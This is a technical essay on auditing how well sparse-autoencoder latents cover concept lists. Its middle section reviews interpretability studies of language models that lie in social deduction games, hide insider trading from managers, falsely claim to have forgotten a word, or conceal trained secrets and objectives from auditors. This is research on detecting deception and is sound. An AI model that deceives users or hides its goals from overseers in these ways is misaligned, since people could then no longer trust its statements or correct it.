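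Removing the word edge would fix those misses but add false matches, because "bor" also begins "border" and "conf" begins "conference". Presa and de Oliveira instead wrote out the proper forms of each word and tested the pattern against all of them. A researcher can easily do the same for a concept list by running the pattern, before the search, on a short file of forms it must find and another of words it must ignore. Software that strips word endings saves some of this work, but it may treat "boredom" as a separate word even when it reduces "bored" and "boring" to the same stem.

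Presa and de Oliveira also report that a single language model judge would reject synonyms, such as "dread" for horror, "frustration" for confusion or "awkwardness" for embarrassment, as the wrong emotion. They therefore used a panel of five models from different developers and required at least three to agree. They write that this accommodates the variation in synonyms, but they don't report how many cases the panel changed.

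These judges classified text that the model wrote while the researchers amplified a latent, not descriptions of latents. In the main test, they chose one of 12 emotions for each text. A passage of 60 words or more gives a judge much more evidence than a six-word description. A judge that must pick one of the 12 may also choose "horror" for a text full of dread because no other option fits better, whereas a judge in a coverage count can answer no.

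The arithmetic of voting carries over, however. If each judge independently accepts a correct synonym with probability *p*, the panel accepts it with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

The panel accepts the synonym 84% of the time when *p* = 0.7 but only 32% when *p* = 0.4, which is worse than a single judge's 40%. A panel therefore misses fewer of the synonyms that most judges accept, but more of those that most judges reject.

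Voting also can't correct an error that the judges share. When Presa and de Oliveira amplified a randomly chosen latent, the model produced incoherent text, and the panel classified it as "confusion" in six of seven samples. If a rubric for a coverage count is too strict about synonyms, all five judges will probably be too strict, so the researcher should change the rubric before paying for a panel.

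### What aliases recover and what they admit

Adding aliases is the most direct remedy for synonyms. In a passage of their 1987 paper that Durusau quotes on the blog *Another Word For It*, Furnas and colleagues report that rich alias lists or weighted indexes can improve success rates by factors of three to five, where success meant that users reached the thing they wanted. A coverage count also has to avoid counting concepts that have no matching latent, and aliases affect that too.

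A researcher has a list of 50 medical conditions. The dictionary has latents that single out 30 of them, so the true coverage is 60%, though the researcher doesn't know this. Searching the latents' descriptions for the conditions' names finds 18 matches. Seventeen are correct, but the match for "shingles" is a description of roofing materials.

The researcher then adds several aliases for each condition. "Myocardial infarction" recovers heart attack, "hypertension" recovers high blood pressure, and other aliases recover six more. But five aliases produce false matches for conditions that have no latent:

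- "consumption", an old name for tuberculosis, matches "household energy consumption"
- "fits", for epilepsy, matches "clothing that fits well"
- "temperature", for fever, matches "weather forecasts and temperature"
- "the blues", for depression, matches "jazz and the blues"
- "lockjaw", for tetanus, matches "Lockjaw and other comic-book characters"

| Search | Right matches | False matches | Misses | Reported coverage |
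|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 17 | 1 | 13 | 36% |
| Names and all aliases | 25 | 6 | 5 | 62% |
| Names and aliases, without those five | 25 | 1 | 5 | 52% |

With all the aliases, the reported coverage is within two percentage points of the true 60%, but only because six false matches offset five misses. Dropping the five bad aliases improves the search, leaving the same correct matches and fewer false ones, but moves the reported coverage further from 60%. A researcher who judged the alias list by how plausible the total looked would therefore keep the worse list.

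A researcher can spot most of the bad aliases in advance. "Fits" and "temperature" are everyday words with many uses, and the Bell System Technical Journal report found that common words tended to be less specific in all its data. But the correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.30, so frequency alone is a poor filter. "Lockjaw", for example, is rare and still failed. It is more reliable to send a judge every match that depends on an alias, along with the concept's gloss. A judge told that tuberculosis is a lung disease should reject a match with household energy, so the researcher can keep a long list of aliases.

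Aliases for closely related concepts need extra care. The Bell researchers found that people were significantly more likely to give two things the same name when they were similar. On a list with both "fear" and "anxiety", "dread" is a reasonable alias for either, but if it is an alias for both, a single latent described as "dread" will add two concepts to the count.

### Embeddings and lenient judges

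Embedding similarity would probably find both the heart attack and boredom latents without an alias list. To find more matches, a researcher can embed several phrasings of each concept and keep the highest score, or lower the threshold, but both changes add false matches from neighbouring concepts. Embedding models can also give opposites such as boredom and excitement fairly high scores, since people write about them in similar contexts. A search for one might then return the other, especially with a lower threshold.

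A judge can do better if the rubric mentions synonyms. One possible wording is "Accept a description that uses another name for the same thing. Do not accept a different thing that often occurs with it." With this instruction, the judge should accept "myocardial infarction" for heart attack and still reject "chest pain".

For emotions, the line between a synonym and a related emotion is much less clear. Dread is the expectation of something terrible, while horror is more often a reaction to it, so the judge had some reason to reject "dread". "Frustration" is even further from confusion. Telling the judge to accept such pairs reduces misses, but if the list contains both emotions, it also obscures the difference that the count is supposed to measure.

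Presa and de Oliveira show that the strictness of the judge's question can change how two models compare. They had judges assess the same texts with a strict question, whether a text "primarily expresses" an emotion, and a soft one, whether it "plausibly evokes" it. Llama and Gemma covered nearly the same number of emotions under the soft question, but Llama covered far more under the strict one, because its texts tended to name the emotion while Gemma's suggested it through scenes and images. Like Gemma's texts, a description of surface tokens suggests the concept without naming it. A lenient judge would count many such descriptions as matches and a strict one would count few, so it is worth reporting both figures.

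### Several descriptions for each latent

No change to the search can recover a second meaning that the explainer left out. One solution is to write several descriptions of each latent, as Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) do in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Their method, PRISM, collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a latent's activations, instead of only the strongest few. It embeds the excerpts and sorts them into five groups with similar meanings. An explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes what the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group share. In the tides example, shopping pages and texts about the sea would probably fall into different groups and get separate descriptions.

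Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write ten texts for it and comparing the latent's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a text written for the description activates the latent more than a random text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Units | Existing description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
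|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The existing descriptions for GPT-2 XL come from OpenAI's neuron study, and those for the two sets of latents come from Neuronpedia. In a coverage count, misses depend on the best of the five descriptions, because one good description is enough to find a concept. But the search uses all five without identifying the good one, so false matches depend on their average quality.

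By this measure, PRISM works well for neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, but there is little evidence that it helps with SAE latents. On Gemma Scope, even the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored below Neuronpedia's single description, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the average score was below 0.5. The descriptions within each set of five were also most similar for Gemma Scope latents, which suggests that few of these latents had a second meaning. In one example, all five descriptions were about time and differed only in context. Such a set could still help with synonyms, since it offers five wordings instead of one.

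With five descriptions per latent, a dictionary of 65,536 latents would have 327,680 descriptions, each of which could produce a false match. Using more groups involves a similar tradeoff, since it raised the score of the best description but lowered the average. Kopf and colleagues also warn that a fixed number of groups can't guarantee that the descriptions cover every concept a latent responds to, or even the most important ones. A reasonable compromise would be to search only the descriptions that pass their test.

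### Describing what a latent promotes

The war example in the table of misses comes from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). The latent activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, its inputs and its effect on the output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An ordinary description would probably mention only the competition.

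Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output side in two ways. The cheaper one takes the latent's decoder direction *d* and computes

$$s = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and the matrix *W* turns the model's last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result *s* therefore estimates how much the latent raises or lowers each token's score. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in *s* and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. The other method amplifies the latent while the model processes 32 short random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. Neither method needs a large search for text that activates the latent.

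In one test, a judge saw three sets of texts and used a latent's description to pick the set that the model wrote with that latent amplified. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge succeeded 49% of the time with ordinary descriptions and 57% with those from the first output method, compared with 33% for guessing. Giving the explainer evidence from both inputs and outputs also raised the share of descriptions that passed a simple test of what activates the latent, from about 57% to 67%. Combining the evidence could therefore reduce misses even for concepts that have nothing to do with outputs.

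Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they covered different but complementary aspects. For example, one latent's ordinary description is about political events, and its output description is about days, weeks and months. For another 13, the descriptions had no clear relation. So for about a third of these latents, searching the output descriptions as well could find concepts that the ordinary ones omit.

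In the remaining 23 cases, the output description was more general than the ordinary one, which brings back the problem of overbroad descriptions. Promoted words can also mislead. The London latent in GPT-2 small promotes "Whale" because of the trader nicknamed the "London Whale", and an explainer given this word could add a false match for whales. In the emotion study, a language model gave the highest possible rating to a latent whose top tokens were all about comedy, but amplifying the latent produced embarrassment in two of three samples.

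Output descriptions can also miss a concept. The Llama latent that responded most distinctively to scenes of boredom promotes "wait", "waiting" and "patience". Another promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact", yet amplifying it produced awe in all three samples. Searching the promoted words for "boredom" or "awe" would miss these latents. More generally, Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express, and may work poorly for latents that track something like position in a text.

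The output methods can also describe latents that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and used their output descriptions and promoted tokens to build new prompts. These prompts activated 576 of the latents, which suggests that the original text sample lacked the right input. But for 423 of those, the successful prompt had just one token after the marker that opens a text. Such a prompt shows that the latent can activate, but gives little evidence of what it would respond to in ordinary writing. A match that depends on one of these descriptions needs more checking than most.

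If a researcher searches both kinds of description, it makes sense to keep the results separate. The dictionary may have a latent that responds to talk of war but none that makes the model talk about war, or the reverse.

### Names from a fixed vocabulary

Synonyms would stop being a problem if latents could only have names from the concept list. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to place images and matching captions close together in one space. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image activations and embedded the 20,000 most common English words. They then named each latent with the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the latent's direction, rather than letting an explainer choose the wording.

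The names depend heavily on which words are in the vocabulary. Two latents were both named "bridge", although one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave each latent the more specific name. Removing "bridge" instead changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of the right types.

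A list of European cities would get two false matches from latents for bridges, because the method always picks the nearest word, even when no word is close. The obvious protection is to leave a latent unnamed when its similarity to the nearest word is below a minimum. In a user study, latents with higher similarity scores had more consistent images and more accurate names. But some latents with consistent images still had poor names, perhaps because the vocabulary lacked the right word.

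Rao and colleagues also ran a small test that is close to a coverage count. They used the labels of an image dataset as the vocabulary, which removed the differences in wording, then dropped latents below a similarity threshold and merged those with the same name. The resulting labels were still inaccurate. Their overlap with the correct labels was 18.3 out of 100, compared with 22.0 for matching images to the labels directly with CLIP.

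For a language model, a researcher could get some of the same benefit by giving the explainer the concept list and asking it to choose an entry or answer "none of these". This would prevent a miss that occurs because the explainer writes "tedium" instead of "boredom". But the descriptions would no longer be independent of the list. An explainer given a list that includes "Prague" is more likely to label a set of snippets about bridges as "Prague". It is safer to have the explainer write a free description before it is given the list, and to record any entry it then chooses as separate evidence.

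## Looking for deception in the descriptions

Deception belongs on almost any list of safety concepts, and a search of the descriptions will usually find a match. People often write about fraud, betrayal and lies, so a large dictionary probably has several latents for such text. But a researcher who lists "deception" often wants to know whether a latent activates when the model itself deceives someone. A latent that responds only to writing about deception is then a false match. The search will also miss a latent that tracks the model's own lies if its description mentions only honesty.

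### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, searched for deception latents by their descriptions and then tested them on models that were lying. They reduced the party game Secret Hitler to one decision. The prompt contains an invented record of five rounds and gives the model the role of Fascist Leader, who wins if the other players elect them president. In the sixth round, two players demand to know whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon the offence. The model will therefore probably lose if it answers honestly, but may win if it lies.

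All 38 models lied at least once, but each model had only 2 to 30 trials, too few for reliable rates, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt also includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the game can't show that models lie spontaneously. These limitations matter less for testing latents, which requires only a clear false statement from a model whose prompt contains the truth.

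### Inactive latents and failed steering

DeLeeuw and colleagues used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2. They searched the descriptions for keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They then checked the latents on lies from the game and on examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid its insider trading from its managers.

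Four latents stayed inactive in most of the examples. Their descriptions were "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only one of the expected latents, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. Either of the first two descriptions would have been enough to mark deception as found in a coverage count.

The secrecy latent may not detect lies either. The game is about hidden roles, so an honest player's transcript is full of secrecy too. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report the layer, the number of transcripts, or how the latent behaved when a model told the truth. An appendix describes the "deception and betrayal" latent as "consistently flagged", which may mean only that the keyword search kept returning it.

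They also tried steering, which means pushing a latent's activation up or down while the model writes. They used a dictionary that the company Goodfire had trained for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of the game with Snails and Slugs instead of political parties. They hand-picked over 100 latents and set them to values between −1 (full suppression) and +1 (the maximum). Suppressing deception latents one at a time did not stop the model from lying. When they steered the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both extremes. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented a lie, but made the output badly incoherent.

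As expected, adjusting a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them. Steering therefore worked for a subject but not for lying. The one partial exception was the latent described as "People falling for deception or trickery". Turning it up could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not, although its description is about the victims of deception.

These latents can still affect what the model writes. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered six Goodfire latents related to deception and role-play, including the one for tactical deception. After a prompt that told the model to focus on its own focusing, suppressing these latents made it nearly always claim to be conscious, and amplifying them made such claims much rarer. They kept steering values between −0.6 and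 +0.6, where Goodfire's latents are reportedly most stable. The more extreme values used in the Secret Agenda experiments may partly explain the incoherent text there.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

There are at least four explanations for the inactive latents, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The descriptions are wrong | The latents stay inactive on ordinary articles about deception |
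| The latents respond to text about deception, but not to the model's own lying | They activate on those articles but not on the model's lies |
| The dictionary has no latent for lying | No latent separates lies from honest answers in the same game, although a classifier using the raw activations does |
| The layer or the dictionary is unsuitable | A latent in another layer, or in a dictionary trained on conversations, does separate them |

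The game's prompt provides a quick test of the first two. The full version introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and then discusses lying at length. A latent for talk about deception should activate on those lines, even if it is inactive during the model's speech. If it doesn't activate on those lines either, its description is probably wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't break their results down by token, and the shortened prompt they wrote for Gemma may have left out some of these lines.

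### Talk about deception and the model's own conduct

Templeton and colleagues warned about the second explanation when they reported latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and caution against reading much into the existence of such latents. For example, a model needs to represent deception to summarize a crime novel.

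A single latent can respond both to discussion of a danger and to an instance of it. Templeton and colleagues found one that activates on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. They hoped that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger would also respond to concrete cases. Their secrecy latent gives this some support. When they held it at five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user.

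The clearest evidence that the two can differ comes from another game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play a game in which two impostors secretly kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out. They chose the latents whose activations differed most between answers written under instructions to be honest and answers written under instructions to be dishonest. They then scored each latent by the probability that it was more active on a random impostor example from the game than on a random crewmate example, where 0.5 again means guessing.

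| Description of the latent | Score |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

A judge would accept both "Acts of deception" and "Contexts involving deception" as matches for "deception", but the second latent scores far below 0.5, which means it was usually more active for crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to deception that someone is analysing rather than committing, which makes sense because crewmates spend the meetings working out who is lying. The best-scoring latent has a description about honesty, so a strict search for "deception" would miss it.

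The scores don't prove that any of these latents detects lies. Impostors sometimes tell the truth, and their prompts differ from those of crewmates, so a latent could score well by responding to the assigned role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility. Steering failed here too, since small adjustments didn't change how the impostors played and large ones made them hallucinate.

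### Missing concepts and unsuitable dictionaries

Other studies make it less likely that the information is missing altogether. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lie detectors trained on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on its SAE latents. The detectors trained on latents did about as well on most datasets, though usually slightly worse. This dictionary therefore preserved most of the information that separates lies from honest answers. But a detector can combine many latents, so the dictionary may still have no single latent for lying.

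DeLeeuw and colleagues cite their own experiment as evidence that latents carry useful information even when their descriptions fail. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared latent activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups separated clearly, but the most distinctive latents had descriptions such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". Responses that make the trade would naturally contain more of this material than refusals, so the separation may have little to do with deception.

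*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adding an "honesty vector" to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B made it a much worse impostor in such a game. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to 80% or 95%, depending on the steering method. Win rates measure lying only indirectly, but the result suggests that the Secret Agenda experiments failed because of the chosen latents, not because the model couldn't be steered toward honesty.

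The choice of layer may matter too. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), one of the most responsive latents in layer 16 was active almost only when the prompt asked for truthful answers. In layer 32, the pattern reversed, and activation was strong under deceptive instructions. A search limited to layer 16 might therefore find a latent for truthfulness and none for deception. But these latents could be responding to the instructions rather than the answers, since the two changed together.

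A dictionary's training text can also be a poor fit. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs without conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, although some latents activated on such conversations anyway. DeLeeuw and colleagues mention a version of the Gemma dictionary for the chat-tuned model, which should suit the game better. But latent numbers are specific to one dictionary. If the researchers looked up the numbers in one version and tested them in the other, the inactive latents would have had nothing to do with deception. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened, and checking would be easier than any of the tests in the table of explanations.

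### Where reading descriptions helps

Descriptions are more useful when the hidden thing is a topic. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. The researchers then tested which methods helped a second language model, the auditor, guess the secret. They took the set-up from an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, who had trained a model to conceal an objective.

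Cywiński and colleagues didn't search the whole dictionary. They ranked the latents active on selected tokens of a prompt by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where *ā* is the latent's average activation on those tokens and *d* is how often it is active in general. At equal strength, a latent active on one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one active on one in ten, which pushes latents for punctuation and common words down the list. The auditor then received information about the top latents, in the form of descriptions or of the tokens closest to their directions.

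This consistently raised the auditor's success rate, though less than the much simpler method of starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and letting it continue. The descriptions were useful here, unlike in the Secret Agenda game. The auditor needed only a clue, so a few irrelevant descriptions did little harm. Also, "gold" is a topic, and an explainer can recognise topics from snippets of text.

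*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also found hidden objectives by starting with activations. In one test, the researchers trained models to promote an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on the promotion than on ordinary text, and the top ones activated on phrases naming the dessert. A concept list written in advance would be unlikely to include it.

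Activations can also lead to a latent that a search for "deception" would miss. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. Just before the false claim, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they amplified it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. The latent also responds to dilemmas in fiction, so it isn't a match for lying, but it was a better lead than any keyword search would have given.

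### Specifying a topic, an act or an intention

The entry "deception" is therefore too ambiguous for a safety list, and a short gloss such as "misleading others" doesn't help. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage. An impostor who draws attention to another player's real movements deceives without lying. Even with these definitions, the two are easy to confuse. The same paper gives hallucination as an example of lying without deception, although a hallucinated error is not normally intentional.

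A clearer list would have three separate entries.

| Entry | The latent should activate on | The latent should not activate on |
|---|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | A crewmate accusing someone of lying | An impostor's false alibi that doesn't mention lying |
| Lying as an act by the model | The model saying it was in a room when its prompt shows that it was not | The same sentence when it is true |
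| Intention to mislead | A true remark that an impostor makes to divert suspicion | The same remark from a crewmate trying to help |

The dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes close to what the last two entries need. It labels each of 6,464 statements from Among Us games by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false given what the speaker knew. A latent for lying should activate on false statements from both crewmates and impostors, while one that activates on everything impostors say is probably tracking their role. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 of the crewmates' false statements by instructing the model to make them. The dataset also leaves out statements that mislead without being false, which matter most for testing intention.

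Descriptions can support a match for the topic of deception, but they are poor evidence for the act or the intention. An explainer given short snippets of web text has no examples of the model's own behavior. Goodfire's descriptions often mention "the assistant", so its explainer probably was given conversations. But a snippet containing "I am a Snail" doesn't show that the statement is a lie if the line assigning the role is thousands of tokens earlier. A judge should therefore record "deception and betrayal" as a match for the topic only, and leave the act and the intention undecided until someone has compared the latent's activations on lies and honest answers.

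## Auditing the matches and correcting the count

Most concepts are easier to check than lying is. A few ordinary sentences are usually enough to show whether a latent responds to a concept such as Camden or copper. A researcher who wants to rely on a coverage count can therefore test a sample of the matching decisions behind it and use the errors to correct the total.

The researcher should check separate random samples of the matched and unmatched concepts. Checking only the matches can lower the count but never raise it, because it can't find concepts that were wrongly left unmatched. Hand-picked examples are also unreliable, since their error rate may differ from that of the rest of the list. The researcher can check every concept on a short list, such as the 32 boroughs behind Anthropic's 60% figure.

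### Testing a match against its siblings

A sibling is another concept in the same category at the same level of detail. For example, Hackney and Islington are siblings of Camden. The test that takes the least compute uses only the description, which the judge sees again with the sibling's name and gloss in place of the original. If the judge accepts "locations in London" for Hackney as well as for Camden, the description fits the whole category and the match fails. This test takes one extra question per sibling, and it also shows when a judge isn't applying the rubric's rule about broader descriptions.

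A latent can still be broader than its description, so the researcher next tests it on text. The researcher writes five sentences about Camden, then copies them with "Hackney" or "Islington" in place of the name. Changing only the name keeps the subject, length and style the same. The researcher also writes a few sentences about Camden in New Jersey to test the other sense of the word. The table shows invented results for four latents, with the strongest activation in each set of sentences.

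| Description | Camden, London | Same sentences with Hackney | Camden, New Jersey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Camden and its markets" | 9.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Holds |
| "the London borough of Camden" | 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.2 | Fails, since it responds to other boroughs too |
| "references to Camden" | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.5 | Fails if the gloss specifies the London borough |
| "nightlife in Camden" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Fails, since the description is wrong |

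The second latent shows why the sentences are necessary. Its description would pass the first test easily, because nobody would accept it for Hackney.

One workable rule is to accept a match if the latent activates clearly on at least four of the five Camden sentences and its activation on every sibling sentence stays below half of its strongest Camden activation. Choosing these thresholds before seeing any results matters more than their exact values.

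Short test sentences can make a correct match look wrong. Tian and colleagues found that many latents did not activate even on shortened versions of their own examples, with only ten tokens on either side of the activating word. They therefore kept only latents that activated on at least 90% of these snippets. This requirement and a minimum number of examples together excluded 79% of the latents in a dictionary of a million. An auditor should include one of the latent's known activating passages, at full length, among the test sentences. If the latent doesn't activate on that passage, the test is probably set up incorrectly, for example with a latent number from the wrong dictionary.

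When a match fails, the search may have overlooked a different latent for the concept. The auditor should look for one, as they would for an unmatched concept, before recording the concept as absent.

### Trying to break a match

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) put latents that seemed to respond to reasoning through a much harsher test than five favorable sentences. They selected the latents by activation rather than by description. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text.

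They counted a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it responded much more to reasoning than to other text, did not respond to other text that merely contained phrases common in reasoning, and still responded when someone reworded the reasoning without changing its logic.

To test the second condition, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. In the main tests, this raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, which makes a chance effect more likely to count. If we count only large effects, the range is 23% to 66%, which is still a lot for latents that a simple comparison of activations would have accepted.

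They then examined 248 of the latents that had passed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read examples of the text that activated each one and proposed what it might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, which succeeded if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning samples
- a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the latent, which succeeded if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum

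Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning latent and, with high confidence, classified 236 as responding to something else. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of "We are given".

An auditor can do the same for Camden. If the latent's examples mostly mention a council or a street market, the auditor writes about councils and markets elsewhere. To test a paraphrase, the auditor replaces "Camden" with "the London borough that includes Hampstead and King's Cross station". Failing this test is less serious for a place name than for a concept such as reasoning or deception, which has no fixed wording, because a latent that responds only to the word "Camden", in the right sense, may be all the researcher needs.

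Knowing when to stop is difficult with this method, because someone who keeps trying will probably find text that wrongly activates almost any latent. It would help to run the same number of rounds on a few latents that clearly track their concepts. If those fail as often as the rest, the test is too strict to be informative.

Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by differences in activation, since several latents together may still represent reasoning. But their result matters for the rest of the audit, because searching for a latent by activation can also produce false matches.

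### Finding latents for the unmatched concepts

For an unmatched concept, the auditor runs sentences about the concept and sentences about its siblings through the model, then ranks all the latents by how much more active they are on the first set than on the second. The auditor then puts the top-ranked latents through the same tests as the matches. An easier test would inflate the number of misses and therefore the corrected count.

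The final tests need new sentences because the first set was used to choose the latent. Suppose 1,000 latents are each active on about half of all sentences, for reasons unrelated to Camden. Given five Camden sentences and five Hackney ones, each latent has a one in 1,024 chance of being active on all the Camden sentences and none of the Hackney ones, so about one of the 1,000 will separate the two sets perfectly by luck. That latent has only a one in 1,024 chance of doing so again on ten new sentences.

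*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* provides a larger example of this check, using bird photographs that people had labelled for 312 attributes, such as the pattern on the breast. For each attribute, the researchers picked the latent whose activations best matched the labels by F1 score. They then used an image model to change a single attribute in photographs, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the chosen latent switched on or off accordingly.

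The two tests sometimes gave different results. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each image, agreement with the labels generally improved as the dictionary grew, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A latent can match the label "spotted breast" because it responds to something that often appears in the same photographs, such as a certain background. An edited pair keeps the background the same, much as the paired sentences about Camden and Hackney differ only in the name.

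The researchers also found that groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents did. An auditor may find the same with text, where one latent might represent Camden's markets and another its council. The matching rule should specify whether such a group counts as coverage, since otherwise two auditors could reach different totals from the same evidence.

Once a latent passes, its description shows why the search missed it, and whether a better search could have found it or only a new description would help. If the researcher then changes the search, the old audit doesn't apply to the new version. The new audit should include some concepts that were not in the old one, because a search tuned to fix ten known misses will do better on those ten than on the rest of the list.

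If the auditor finds no latent for a concept, the concept may still have one that the test sentences didn't activate, or one in another layer. "Absent" therefore means only that the auditor found no latent with this test.

### Agreement between two judges

Some decisions will be close, so a second judge should repeat part of the audit without seeing the first judge's answers. Ideally, each judge writes their own test sentences, because choosing them is part of the judgment.

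Suppose two judges both check 40 matches. They agree that 22 hold and 10 fail, and disagree on the other 8, with each judge accepting 4 that the other rejects. Their agreement is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Some of it would happen by chance, because each judge accepts 65% of the matches. Two judges who accepted matches at random at that rate would agree 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

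$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.56$$

An agreement score of 0.56 is moderate, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Publishing the disputed cases is also useful. The share of correct matches ranges from 55% if all eight disputed matches are wrong to 75% if all eight are right.

The usual formulas leave out this uncertainty, so it is easy to forget. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat the human answer as the truth, assuming that people don't disagree or that an agreed procedure has settled any disagreement.

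### A worked correction

In an invented example, a search of the written descriptions finds matches for 150 of 200 concepts, so the reported coverage is 75%. An auditor checks a random 50 of the 150 matches and finds that 35 are correct. A search by activation finds no other latent for the remaining 15 concepts. The auditor also checks all 50 unmatched concepts and finds that 10 do have a latent.

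If 70% of the audited matches are correct, about 105 of the 150 matches should be correct. Adding the 10 missed matches gives 115 concepts, or 57.5% of the list.

| | Present in the dictionary | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 105 (estimated) | 45 (estimated) | 150 |
| Not matched | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 115 | 85 | 200 |

A different sample of 50 matches would have given a somewhat different answer. With *N* concepts on the list, *M* of them matched, *n* matches audited and a share *h* of those holding, the standard error is

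$$\text{SE} = \frac{M}{N}\sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)\frac{h(1-h)}{n-1}} = 0.75\sqrt{\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{0.21}{49}} \approx 0.040$$

The factor of two thirds accounts for the third of the matches that the auditor has already checked. The unmatched concepts add no sampling error because the auditor checked all of them. Taking 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 65%, which excludes the reported 75%. The interval covers only sampling error. Mistakes by the auditor, or disagreements like the eight above, add further uncertainty.

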